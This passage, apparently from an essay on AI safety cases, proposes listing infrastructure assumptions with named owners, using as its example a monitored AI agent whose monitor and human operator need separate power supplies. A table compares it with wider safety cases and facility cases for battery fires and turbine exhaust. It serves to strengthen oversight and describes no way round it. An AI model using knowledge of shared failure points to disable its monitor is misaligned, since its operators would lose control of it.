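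For a monitored AI agent, one entry might be the assumption that the monitor and the human operator have separate power supplies. The evidence would be a test twice a year in which staff switch off each supply in turn. A named manager at the data centre would be responsible for the assumption and have to tell the developer before changing the wiring. If a test failed, the developer would suspend the agent until someone fixed the fault.

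Safety engineers already use similar tools. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs, which track each hazard and can link to the work needed to reduce it. They also describe "risk owners", who decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Including infrastructure would add a few pages, some regular tests and a clause in the contract with the cloud company.

The weakness is that a developer could write "the power supply is reliable", name a junior employee as the owner and never check. The owner must therefore have the authority to stop the system or repair the fault. The list would also leave out any harm that does not affect the model's behaviour. Exhaust from a turbine can make people ill even when every safeguard works, so a developer would have no reason to list an assumption about it.

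The remedies therefore suit different harms, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Safeguards that share a power supply | Battery fire that injures a worker | Turbine exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider safety case | Covered | Covered | Covered if pollution counts as harm |
| Separate facility case | Easily missed | Covered | Covered if the facility runs the turbines |
| Assumptions with an owner | Covered if someone lists the supply | Not covered | Not covered |

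For a safety case about model behaviour, the list of assumptions is the best place to start, because it covers the hardware that the argument depends on and takes little work. The list would not help people who live beside the turbines, who need an enforced air permit or a facility case that a regulator can reject.
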